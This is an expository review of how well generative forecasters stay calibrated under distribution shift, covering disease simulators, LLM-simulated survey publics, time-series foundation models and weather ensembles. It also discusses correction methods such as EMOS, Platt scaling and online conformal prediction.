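Patient simulators have so far kept most of their ability to rank people by risk when researchers tested them on data from a new country or a later year. There is less evidence on whether the risks they predict stay accurate. Simulated publics do worst on new questions, which are the ones pollsters and ministries would most like to answer without a survey. Pretrained models of sales, traffic and similar series are often close to calibrated on average, but they still make large errors that don't show up in the average.

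### Patients in another country

Delphi-2M takes a person's past diagnoses, each with the age at which it first appeared in the records, and gives a daily rate $\lambda_i$ for death and for every disease it covers. It treats these events as competing to happen first. If the waiting time for each is exponential, then

$$P(\text{next event is }j)=\frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad P(j\text{ within a year})=1-e^{-365\lambda_j}.$$

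The second expression assumes that the rate stays constant through the year. To simulate a future, the program draws a waiting time for every event, keeps the shortest, adds that event to the history and recalculates all the rates.

The developers mainly measured how well the model ranks people, using a statistic called the AUC. This is the chance that, of two people of the same sex and similar age, the model gave a higher rate of a disease to the one who went on to develop it than to the one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average AUC was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis of UK Biobank participants held out of training. That figure overstates how well the model predicts, because the next diagnosis often comes within weeks from an illness already under way. A stricter test used records up to a fixed date, skipped the following year and scored predictions for the year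 after that. The AUC was then 0.69 in UK Biobank and 0.67 for Danes aged 50 to 80. That loss of 0.02 is small given that the Danish data lacked information on smoking, drinking and weight.

The AUC doesn't measure calibration. If Delphi-2M doubled every predicted rate in Denmark, its AUC there would stay the same. In UK Biobank, the predicted rates closely matched the observed ones within five-year age bands, but *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* discusses only the ranking for Denmark. A Danish health planner could expect the model to rank roughly the right people near the top, but would still have to check whether about 8% of the people given an 8% risk develop the disease.

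The simulated futures are also much more accurate for groups than for individuals. The developers simulated one future from age 60 for each of about 63,000 held-out participants, and disease rates at ages 70 to 75 matched the real ones well. But only 17% of the diagnoses simulated for the first year were correct, and fewer than 14% twenty years on. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12–13% of the time.

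### How volunteer bias gets into a simulated future

Only 5.5% of the nine million people invited to join UK Biobank took part, according to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, and they were healthier and better educated than the general population. Such selection can bias a forecast. Suppose half a country has careful habits and a 5% chance of developing a disease within ten years, while the other half has a 15% chance, so the true rate is 10%. If careful people are three times as likely to volunteer, they make up three quarters of the sample, and its rate is only 7.5%. A model that can't distinguish the two groups will learn this lower rate, and testing it on other volunteers won't reveal the error. If a planner uses the model to simulate the whole country, a third more people will fall ill in reality than it forecasts.

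The problem comes from differences between people that the records leave out. If the records showed who had careful habits, the model could learn both rates and the problem would go away, but Delphi-2M has only rough categories for weight, smoking and drinking. Volunteering can also distort the links between variables. When researchers reweighted UK Biobank's participants to resemble the people it had invited, they found that nearly all the associations they tested between pairs of demographic variables were biased, and some reversed direction.

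The way UK Biobank recruited people could also mislead a model. Everyone was alive when they joined, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before that point. Participants also reported their smoking and drinking when they joined, so a model could learn that answering a questionnaire raises the risk of death. The developers broke this link by randomly moving those entries up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. This probably also weakened the real effects of smoking and weight in the data.

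Not every participant in Delphi-2M's training data has linked hospital records. For diseases that appear only in those records, the model predicts rates that are on average ten times higher for people who have some other hospital record. Part of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But part of it only reflects whose records were available, so having a hospital record would mean something different in a country with complete hospital registers.

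### Newer health simulators

*DT-Transformer* (Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues, 2026) adapted Delphi-2M's design to the routine records of 1.7 million patients at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group. The model's median AUC was 0.871 for the next diagnosis, but fell to 0.713 when it used records up to the end of 2022 to predict new diagnoses in 2024. It predicted death less well than age and sex alone (0.693 against 0.716). Delphi-2M's AUC for death as the next event was 0.97, probably in large part because final illnesses were already in the records. DT-Transformer's predicted yearly rates tracked the observed ones across several orders of magnitude, but agreement over so wide a range is possible even with a 30% error in any one disease. The 2024 test measured transfer to a later year but not to a new population, because most of the patients were also in the training data.

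*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) tested a model called HealthFormer on four other studies without adjusting it. The median correlation between predicted and actual measurements ranged from 0.39 in an American national survey to 0.70 in an Israeli study, compared with 0.52 in the training cohort. The studies shared different sets of 8 to 74 measurements with that cohort, so these correlations can't be used to rank the populations. The paper also compared simulated treatment effects with the results of published trials. The simulated effect fell inside the trial's 95% interval in 30 of 41 comparisons, whereas about 39 would be expected if the simulations had given the true effects.

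A simulator can forecast well and still get the effects of treatments wrong. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, trained a simulator on intensive-care records, also from Mass General Brigham. It estimates the chance of an event, such as a fall in blood pressure, from 50 sampled futures per patient. Across 19 outcomes, its average AUC on held-out patients was 0.836, against 0.834 for the best of 144 conventional model versions trained on each outcome. Lyu and colleagues then added treatments to the records and sampled again. The model reproduced drugs' side effects, and a drug with no effect barely changed its forecasts. But for the measurements a treatment is meant to correct, the right treatment and its opposite moved the forecasts in the same direction.

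The cause is the same as in the cooling shelter example. Doctors start drugs that raise blood pressure when a patient's pressure is low and not recovering, so in the records an order for such a drug is a sign of low pressure. That association also depends on when doctors at these hospitals prescribe the drug, so it may not hold at a hospital with different prescribing habits.

### Simulated publics

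A language model can simulate a respondent from a few demographic facts or from a long record of one person's earlier answers. The second kind of simulation is called a digital twin. The most favourable test of digital twins used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from 2025 in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions. The twins answered questions withheld from their descriptions with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

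Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones. Hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to the twins' accuracy, measured as 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a prompt with 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a prompt with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

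The two results differ partly because an accuracy of 72% means little without such a baseline. The questions matter too, since the earlier test used well-known surveys and experiments that may appear in the language model's training text. Accuracy in polling also depends on how familiar the questions are. The survey company Verasight first found that simulated samples were accurate to within about four percentage points on frequently asked political questions (Morris and Leff, 2026, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*). But *Synthetic Sampling Report II* (Morris, Leff and Enns) found that simulated samples failed on most new questions and within subgroups, and one setup missed public attitudes on immigration by 11.3 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) also found weak results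 for subgroups when it tested 18 language models against a large American election survey. Small changes in the prompt's wording severely affected the results, so two analysts could simulate the same public and get different answers.

Simulating more people doesn't fix these errors, just as adding members to a weather ensemble doesn't fix its errors. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which they compare to the sampling error in a survey of about ten real people.

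Simulated groups also vary less than real ones. Peng and colleagues found this across their studies, and *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found it for trust in the health system, where the twins' answers clustered near the middle of the scale. Suppose the residents of a town of 100,000 rate their willingness to evacuate from 0 to 100, and those below 30 would refuse to leave. If ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, about 6,700 people (6.7%) would refuse. A simulation with the right mean but half the standard deviation would predict only about 130 (0.13%), and the emergency services would plan for too few refusals.

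*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with a large American survey on 52 attitudes, and found that the attitudes were also more closely linked in the simulated people than in the real ones. A ministry testing a compromise policy on a simulated public would probably find too few people who liked one half and disliked the other. A small survey of real people could correct an error in the average, but, as *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out, it can't supply individual differences that the simulation lacks.

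Asking a language model to predict an average effect directly may work better than having it simulate the people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models predicted the effects of policies and other treatments from researchers' registered plans. The papers reporting the results were released after the models' training cut-offs, and screening for earlier disclosure made it less likely that the results were in the training data. This makes the study the strongest positive evidence here. The forecasts were generally very accurate, and the models gave wider intervals for effects that were harder to predict. This doesn't settle whether the intervals are calibrated, because they could widen in the right places and still be too narrow.

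### Markets and other series

Developers pretrain a time-series model on a large mixture of series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use. A user can then give it the recent values of a new series and get a forecast without further training. Some models sample whole future paths, while many output quantiles directly. A shop that stocks enough to meet the 90% quantile of demand should run short one day in ten.

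Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five such models on six datasets, including product reviews, shop sales and blood glucose. They compared each predicted quantile's stated level with the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted value, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was mostly near or below 5 percentage points, smaller than for two established methods trained on each dataset. Every method had large errors on monthly patent counts.

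A larger study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), found less favourable results, although its figures for some of the same models are similar. Two of these models, TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, had gaps of about 5 points when averaged over 55 datasets. Some models did far worse, including Sundial, which samples future paths and whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. The measured error was about 40% larger on average when each forecast horizon was assessed separately, because intervals that are too narrow for tomorrow and too wide for next week can cancel out when the horizons are pooled.

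Errors also cancelled between high and low forecasts, so overall coverage looked good. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic jams, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. Both models exaggerated the extremes they forecast, whereas weather models trained on squared error understate them.

Newer models may do better on average. *$t_0$* (2026) reports that coverage for the model of that name stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at all eleven levels tested, although both its intervals contained slightly too few outcomes. For a bank, the levels that a model doesn't forecast may matter more. The models in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) forecast only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, so they don't themselves give a 95% interval or the loss to expect one day in a hundred.

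These averages also barely reflect how forecasts perform after a structural break, a lasting change in how a series behaves. Suppose a shop sells about 100 items a day, with a standard deviation of 10, until a rival opens and average sales drop to 70. The old 80% interval, from 87 to 113, now contains only 4% of outcomes. But as in the Paris example, coverage over the whole year barely falls. It is still 78% if the forecasts adjust within ten days. A pretrained model can adjust without retraining because each new day's sales become part of its input, but how quickly and how well it adjusts needs a separate test.

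There is indirect evidence that errors change over time. In the larger study, a simple correction removed 67% of the pooled calibration error when fitted to randomly chosen forecasts, but only 37% when fitted to the earliest ones.

Relying on a forecasting model when the market changes can be expensive, as an older case involving a non-generative model shows. Zillow, an American property website, bought houses to resell and set its offers with the help of a model that estimated future sale prices. In November 2021, as the growth in house prices slowed, the company announced that it would close the business and wrote down the value of its houses by about $300 million. Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, but a shortage of renovation workers had also slowed its resales, so forecasting wasn't the only cause of the loss.

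### How soon an error shows

Zillow had to wait months to learn what a house would fetch, and it kept buying in the meantime. In general, if people act on $r$ forecasts a day, each forecast resolves after $h$ days, and it takes $n$ outcomes to detect an error, then the number of decisions they make before they can detect it is about

$$n+rh.$$

Suppose conditions change so that an event to which a model gives a 10% chance now happens 15% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting this change requires about 320 independent outcomes. The totals below assume 100 forecasts a day.

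| What the forecast is about | Time until it resolves | Decisions made before the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's sales, or an intensive-care event | 1 day | 420 |
| The resale price of a house | 6 months | 18,600 |
| A disease within a year | 1 year | 36,800 |
| A disease within ten years | 10 years | 365,300 |

The table applies only if somebody compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Even then, the comparison can mislead in intensive care, because a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the predicted event.

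How long an error in a simulated public goes unnoticed depends on whether anyone pays for a survey of real people. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built simulated respondents based on people who took a local survey in 2025. They registered predictions for 22 new questions before anyone answered them in 2026, so the answers could not have leaked into the predictions. The polling company Gallup is testing agents built from about 1,000 interviews against its surveys of real people, and says it will consider wider uses only if the evidence supports them. But a client who buys a simulation to avoid paying for a survey never gets this comparison, so a wrong answer can go unnoticed indefinitely unless a policy fails in a way that exposes it.

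Health planners can check a model's first year of simulated diagnoses after one year, but the later years remain untested, and those are when errors compound and new treatments arrive. Nobody can fully score a twenty-year simulation made in 2025 until 2045, and by then hospitals will probably have replaced the model. Old records offer a partial substitute. Denmark's registers go back to the 1970s, so researchers could train a model on records up to 1995, simulate the next twenty years and compare the result with what happened. This would test the method over a long period, but only on the medicine of that time.

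## Can miscalibration be corrected once a forecaster is in use?

A weather service learns within days whether its forecast intervals contained the outcome, so it can correct the next forecasts without changing the model. These corrections work well on ordinary days but help much less with rare extremes, because they are learned from past errors, and few of those errors come from extreme events.

### Adjusting an ensemble's centre and spread

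The classic correction in weather forecasting is ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. It replaces the ensemble with a bell curve,

$$Y\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(a+b\bar X,\;c+dS^2\bigr),$$

where $\bar X$ is the average of the members and $S^2$ is their variance. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct a forecast that runs too warm or too cool, while $c$ and $d$ widen or narrow it. Forecasters choose all four to give the best average score, often the CRPS, on past forecasts.

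For example, an ensemble for Paris might have an average of 37°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C, in a season when its forecasts have been too narrow and 1°C too cool. With $a=1$, $b=1$, $c=1.75$ and $d=1$, the corrected forecast has an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The forecast chance of passing 40°C rises from 2.3% to 16%.

The same four numbers apply to every day, although a model's error on a record hot day may be very different from its usual error. In the study of record heat in 2022, EMOS turned a physics-based ensemble that forecast too few records into one that forecast too many. The choice of past forecasts also matters. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, fitted EMOS to the latest 30 days. A period this short keeps up with the seasons, but it typically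 contains only one or two days from the hottest 5%. A longer period contains more extremes, but also errors from older versions of the model.

EMOS also fixes the shape of the forecast distribution in advance. A bell curve is wrong for rain, which is zero on many days, so Asch and colleagues used a distribution with a spike at zero and a long upper tail. For British wind speeds, Wessel and colleagues used a bell curve cut off at zero. Their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall but gave too little probability to very high winds.

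### Pushing probabilities away from 50%

A language-model forecaster states a single probability, which leaves no spread to adjust. Platt scaling changes the probability itself. In its simplest form,

$$\hat p=\frac{p^{\alpha}}{p^{\alpha}+(1-p)^{\alpha}},$$

which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by $\alpha$. A value above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%, and a value below 1 moves them toward it. The AIA Forecaster uses $\alpha=\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, which has these effects:

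| Stated probability | 5% | 12% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After scaling | 0.6% | 3.1% | 33% | 67% | 92% | 99.4% |

Alur and colleagues chose a value above 1 because they found that language models hedge. One model estimated the chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. Its reasoning gave the record, which had stood for 14 years, a more than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but its final forecast was 97%, to allow for small unknown risks.

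On one set of ForecastBench questions, the average of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.114, and scaling improved it to 0.108. Scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can reduce miscalibration but can't help the system tell likely events from unlikely ones. Alur and colleagues took the scaling factor $\sqrt3$ from earlier research to avoid tuning it to the benchmark. When they instead fitted the correction to a different collection of questions, the improvement was over 40% smaller.

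The correction makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse. If an event is more likely than not but the forecaster gives it a 40% chance, the correction lowers that to 33%. The larger risk is that the forecaster is already overconfident. In Nel's test of models without search, events that Claude Opus 4.5 gave about a 95% chance happened only 70% of the time. The AIA Forecaster's correction would raise that 95% to 99.4%, but lowering it to 70% would take an $\alpha$ of about 0.3. The AIA Forecaster uses search and a different language model, so the two findings are compatible, but they show that a correction suited to one system can harm another. A developer who replaces the underlying model therefore has to check $\alpha$ again.

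Scaling also has its largest proportional effect on small risks. It cuts a 5% estimate to about an eighth of its size. If the true risk is 5%, the cut adds only 0.002 to the expected Brier score, which would be hard to notice on a benchmark, but an insurer that set premiums by the scaled estimate would collect about an eighth of what it needed.

### Training for the tail

Instead of adjusting a model's output, developers can retrain the model with a penalty for the errors that matter most. Wessel and colleagues added a measure of tail miscalibration to the usual training score:

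$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{CRPS}(F_i,y_i)+\gamma\int_0^1\bigl|\hat O_t\,\hat q_t(u)-u\bigr|\,du.$$

Here $t$ is the threshold for an extreme, $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\hat O_t$ is the occurrence ratio. For each outcome above the threshold, one calculates the share of the forecast's distribution above the threshold that lies below that outcome. The $u$-quantile of these shares is $\hat q_t(u)$. If the forecast sizes are right, the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\hat q_t(u)$ equals $u$. The penalty is zero when extremes are as frequent and as large as forecast. If the sizes were right but the occurrence ratio were 1.48, the penalty would be 0.24.

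Both parts are necessary. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only errors in the size of extremes that had occurred, the forecasts got much worse by every other measure. Judging a model only on extreme outcomes encourages exaggerated forecasts in training as well as in evaluation.

They also tried a milder change, which gives extra weight to the part of the CRPS above the threshold by adding

$$\gamma\int_t^\infty\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz.$$

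The table shows how each addition changed the forecasts on later data, compared with training on the CRPS alone. Negative numbers are improvements. The network in the middle rows outputs the same kind of truncated bell curve as EMOS, while the generative network outputs samples.

| Model | Addition | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
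| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Bell-curve network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Bell-curve network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The 187% increase was from a low base, because EMOS was already well calibrated overall. In absolute terms, EMOS improved more in the tail than it worsened elsewhere. The weighted CRPS still seems the better choice, because it removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration from all three models with little loss elsewhere.

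Wessel and colleagues trained each kind of network 100 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The bell-curve networks had almost identical overall calibration and similar CRPS, but some were reasonably well calibrated for strong winds and others were badly miscalibrated. A developer who picks a network by its average score may therefore get one that is badly calibrated for strong winds. Both additions made the networks' calibration for strong winds much more consistent.

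The threshold in these tests was 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h), a strong breeze. About 2.5% of the training observations exceeded it. Wessel and colleagues wanted to use higher thresholds but had too little data, so the results don't show that this kind of training would fix forecasts of destructive storms.

### Training for one decision

A developer can also train a model on what its errors would cost a particular user. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, combine the CRPS with the cost of acting on the forecast:

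$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)+w\,c\bigl(a^*(F),y\bigr),\qquad a^*(F)=\arg\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}\bigl[c(a,Y)\bigr].$$

The decision loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$ is $c(a,y)$, and $a^*(F)$ is the action with the lowest expected decision loss under the forecast $F$. The weight $w$ must stay below 1 because, if a model trains on decision loss alone, errors that don't affect the decision go uncorrected and its distributions degenerate.

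In one test, a wind farm operator commits six hours ahead to supplying a certain amount of power and pays a penalty for any shortfall. Very strong winds are the main danger, because turbines shut down for safety and output falls from its maximum to zero. Such winds made up about 5% of the observations. With $w=0.9$, a diffusion model's decisions cost 11% less when the wind approached or exceeded the shutdown speed, and the gap between expected and actual costs shrank by 22%.

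Those figures cover only occasions selected by the wind that was later observed, so simply shifting the forecasts toward stronger winds would also have improved the figures. Across all occasions, the cost of the decisions barely changed, but decision calibration improved, which would help an operator who has to set money aside for penalties.

In the other practical test, a user in Berlin had to choose a level of frost protection a day ahead. Freezing temperatures made up a quarter of the observations, so ordinary training already covered them well. The added term improved decision calibration by up to about 15% but worsened the CRPS, and the cost of decisions again changed little. With weights above 0.5, some forecasts clustered too tightly around the freezing point.

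The method needs a separate model for each decision-maker and a weight tuned to each task. That may suit a large power company, but a public weather service has thousands of users with different costs and could hardly train a model for each.

### Online conformal prediction

Unlike the corrections described so far, online conformal prediction guarantees future coverage. It keeps adjusting as long as outcomes arrive, which matters because forecasting systems change. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, fitted 90% intervals to the errors of ECMWF's HRES model in 2017 and 2018 and did not update them afterward. For forecasts six hours ahead, the intervals' coverage fell from 88.6% in 2019 to 86.4% in 2021, a period in which ECMWF upgraded the model several times.

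An online method starts with the interval between the ensemble's 5th and 95th percentiles and adds padding to both ends. The padding can be negative, which makes the interval narrower. After each forecast, the padding increases by 0.9 of a fixed step if the outcome fell outside the interval and decreases by 0.1 of the step if it fell inside.

A forecast for Paris might have an ensemble interval of 34–38°C, padding of 0.5°C and a step of 0.2°C, so the published interval is 33.5–38.5°C. If the temperature reaches 39°C, the forecast misses and the padding grows by 0.18°C, to 0.68°C. Each later hit reduces the padding by 0.02°C, so nine hits bring it back to 0.5°C. In the long run, the padding stays level only if 10% of forecasts miss. If more than 10% miss, the padding keeps growing until misses become rarer.

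In symbols, let $c_t$ be the padding for the forecast issued on day $t$, $\eta$ the step size and $\alpha$ the target miss rate, here 0.1. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. A forecast made $\tau$ days ahead can affect the padding only once its outcome is known, so

$$c_{t+\tau}=c_{t+\tau-1}+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha).$$

Add up these equations for $T$ forecasts. Every padding value in between appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

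$$c_{T+\tau}-c_{\tau}=\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha),$$

and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{c_{T+\tau}-c_{\tau}}{\eta T}.$$

The observed miss rate therefore differs from 10% only by the net change in the padding, divided by $\eta T$. The padding can't grow without limit. If temperatures and forecasts always stay within a range of $b$ degrees, padding of $b$ or more covers every possible outcome, so each forecast is a hit and the padding shrinks. In the same way, padding of $-b$ or less always produces a miss. Because outcomes arrive late, the padding can overshoot these limits by up to $\tau$ steps. Asch and colleagues use this to prove that, when the padding starts at zero,

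$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{b+\tau\eta}{\eta T},$$

which approaches zero as $T$ grows.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is or whether the climate stays the same, so it holds under distribution shift. But the bound is loose. With a temperature range of 50°C, a step of 0.2°C and five-day forecasts, it would take 70 years of daily outcomes to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. In practice, the padding moves much less than the worst case in the proof. If it ends the year 1°C from where it began, the miss rate for that year is within 1.4 points of the 10% target.

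### Results for AI weather ensembles

Asch and colleagues applied the method to GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM forecasts of rain and near-surface temperature from 2022 to 2024. They kept a separate correction for every place, variable and lead time. They scaled the adjustments to each place's past errors instead of making them in degrees, so that one step size would work in every climate.

Before correction, most of the 90% intervals contained fewer than 90% of outcomes. The correction helped most where raw coverage was poor, as in GenCast's temperature forecasts over India and the Andes and NeuralGCM's rain forecasts over the Sahara. Afterwards, global average coverage was almost exactly 90%, and it was also close to the target at other levels and at lead times from one to fifteen days. EMOS generally improved calibration too, but its coverage was further from the target. The CRPS hardly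 changed, so the correction didn't achieve its coverage by making intervals needlessly wide.

Some of the error that conformal prediction removed may have come from the choice of reference data. Asch and colleagues used the operational version of GenCast, which Google had adapted to ECMWF's live data, and scored its temperature forecasts against ERA5. The two datasets can differ considerably in mountains, which may account for part of GenCast's poor coverage over the Andes before correction. Conformal prediction adjusts forecasts to whichever record the user treats as true, so intervals corrected against ERA5 may still be wrong for temperatures measured by a town's own thermometer.

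The results were weaker on extreme days. Asch and colleagues counted a day as extreme if its temperature or rainfall was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. The raw ensembles covered a smaller share of outcomes on these days than overall. Correction raised average coverage on extreme days for every model and both variables, but left it below 90%. The improvement was marginal for extreme rain.

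Part of that shortfall is expected, because choosing days by their extreme outcome lowers coverage even for a perfect forecaster. In the earlier example, where half of the variation was predictable, coverage fell to 60%. If 90% of the variation were predictable, coverage would be about 84%. The right target for extreme days is therefore below 90% and depends on how predictable the weather was.

The method probably explains some of the rest, because it adds the same padding to both ends of the interval. On the days in the earlier example, the forecast for Paris centres on 36°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, but the true centre is 38°C. Padding each end by about 1.3°C would restore 90% coverage. Nearly all the remaining misses would be on the hot side, so the temperature would exceed the top of the interval about 10% of the time. An official who assumed a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding the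 top of a 90% interval would face twice that risk. Asch and colleagues suggest tracking a separate correction for each end.

### What an average guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average over many forecasts, not any particular day. A useless forecaster could meet it by publishing an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and one too narrow to contain the outcome on the tenth. Asch and colleagues' CRPS shows that their intervals are far more useful than that, but even sensible intervals can miss the outcome several days in a row.

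Mariya measured this for several ways of building intervals, including an online conformal method, using a simple neural network's temperature forecasts for 2019 to 2021. The online method's coverage was 90% on average. But when one of its five-day forecasts missed at some location, the next day's forecast for the same place also missed about 38% of the time, and for ten-day forecasts the figure was 43%. Both figures would have been about 10% if misses were unrelated from day to day. Misses also tended to occur in many places at once, although on 95% of days the online method's intervals still covered at least 86% of the globe. These intervals were built around single forecasts, so they couldn't widen on days when an ensemble would have shown more uncertainty. Ensemble-based intervals may therefore fail in shorter runs.

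A delay in learning the outcome makes such runs more harmful. Suppose a heatwave lasts from Monday to Friday and exceeds every five-day forecast. The forecasts for those days went out between the previous Wednesday and Sunday, before the first miss. The padding starts to grow only in Monday's forecast for Saturday, when the heatwave is over. With the step size used earlier, the five misses would add 0.9°C to the padding, and removing it would take 45 hits. A larger step would react faster, but it would also make the intervals swing more after ordinary misses.

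The method becomes impractical when delays are longer. A forecaster of disease over ten years would get its first correction after a decade. The method is also hard to apply to language models that forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions, because those forecasts have no interval to widen.

Conformal prediction can't repair forecasts of events that happen once in decades. For a 99.9% interval, a miss raises the padding added to the interval by 0.999 of a step and a hit lowers it by 0.001 of a step, so a well-calibrated system issuing daily forecasts would miss about once every 2.7 years. A flood expected once in 30 years would provide only one miss per generation, and the correction would come after the flood.

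Combining many places provides more cases, but a single storm can cause misses at dozens of neighbouring stations, so those misses aren't independent evidence. Combining places also hides local errors. When Mariya used the same interval width for the whole world, coverage averaged about 94%, which looks cautious. But the intervals were wider than necessary in the tropics, where temperatures vary little, and contained only about 70% of outcomes in large areas at middle and high latitudes.

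## How should a decision-maker test a forecaster and act on its probabilities?

Statistical corrections do little to improve forecasts of rare extremes, so before relying on a forecaster, a city needs to know how well it performs locally and at the levels of heat or rain that would make officials act. A global average score doesn't measure either of these.

### Testing on local data

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry wanted to tell farmers weeks ahead when the monsoon rains would reach them. A farmer who sows too early can lose the crop if dry weeks follow. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) describe the test that guided the ministry's choice of models in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*. They defined the start of the rains as the first five-day wet spell typical of the local wet season, and checked forecasts against Indian rain gauges. They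 compared six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model with the simplest alternative, the average start date in each area.

In India's main monsoon zone, most models' forecasts of the monsoon's onset were about two days more accurate than the average onset date when made up to 15 days ahead. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average date, or worse. No model was best in every region and on every measure, and events generally happened less often than the models' probabilities implied. The ministry therefore blended two AI models, AIFS and NeuralGCM, calibrated the combined forecast and sent it to about 38 million farmers.

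The monsoon starts only once a year, and the AI models were trained on most years since 1979, which left about six for testing. Masiwal and colleagues added 14 more by running the models on 1965 to 1978, before the training data begin. Weather services elsewhere could do the same if they have old station records, though the starting conditions are less accurate for years before satellites. Every method also has to be tested on the same years. Using the average onset date as the forecast gave an error about a day larger when the older years were included, which made the models look better by comparison.

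A decision-maker should test a forecaster at the threshold that matters for the decision. Wessel and colleagues found that the uncorrected physics-based ensemble had an occurrence ratio of 1.14 for temperatures above the 90th percentile, but 1.48 for record temperatures. A city that tested the ensemble only on ordinary hot days would think it nearly calibrated. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) describes a tool that lets users score models on a single hazard, region, period or event.

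Some users care about events far beyond any record. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on weather from 2022. The researchers started from each place's 1979–2021 record and raised the threshold above it in steps. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles' advantage over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble grew for heat as the threshold rose, but shrank for wind at higher thresholds and longer lead times. This is the best evidence so far that generative models can forecast heat far above the record, although the test used grid cells about 170 km across, much too coarse for a single town.

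A physics-based model remains a useful check on AI models, but someone has to maintain it. As *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out, AI models also depend on physics-based modelling for their data and starting conditions, so neglecting physics-based models would weaken both the AI forecasts and the means of checking them.

### Withholding famous events

In *Nature* in March 2026, Shruti Nath and Tim Palmer of Oxford University proposed retraining AI weather models without a set of famous extreme weather events, and using those events only for testing. *More extreme weather is coming* (Nath, 2026) suggests the Great Storm of 1987 in southern England and Hurricane Sandy in 2012 as examples. An event would qualify if it broke a record or was highly unusual, whether or not anyone had forecast it well, because choosing notorious forecasting failures would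 bias the test against the models that had failed.

To test how a model handles an unprecedented event, developers have to remove the whole class of such events from its training data. Removing one storm may not be enough, because the model can learn from similar storms elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific, FourCastNet still forecast 3 of 13 Category 5 storms there about as well as the version trained on everything. A model may need only a few similar cases to learn from. GlobeNewswire's *Can AI Accurately Predict Weather?* (2026) reports that adding as few as five simulated extremes to the training data substantially improved forecasts of such events.

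*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* reports that the developers of the rainfall generator StormGen withheld 96 storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey. They fixed the rule for choosing these windows before generating any storms, so they couldn't pick a boundary that made the model look better.

A list of disasters can't be used to count false alarms, because like any test limited to events that happened, it leaves out the cases where nothing did. Masiwal and colleagues make the same criticism of tests that start each forecast shortly before a known event. Developers could fix this by also keeping quiet periods and storms that never became disasters out of the training data, and scoring them together with the disasters.

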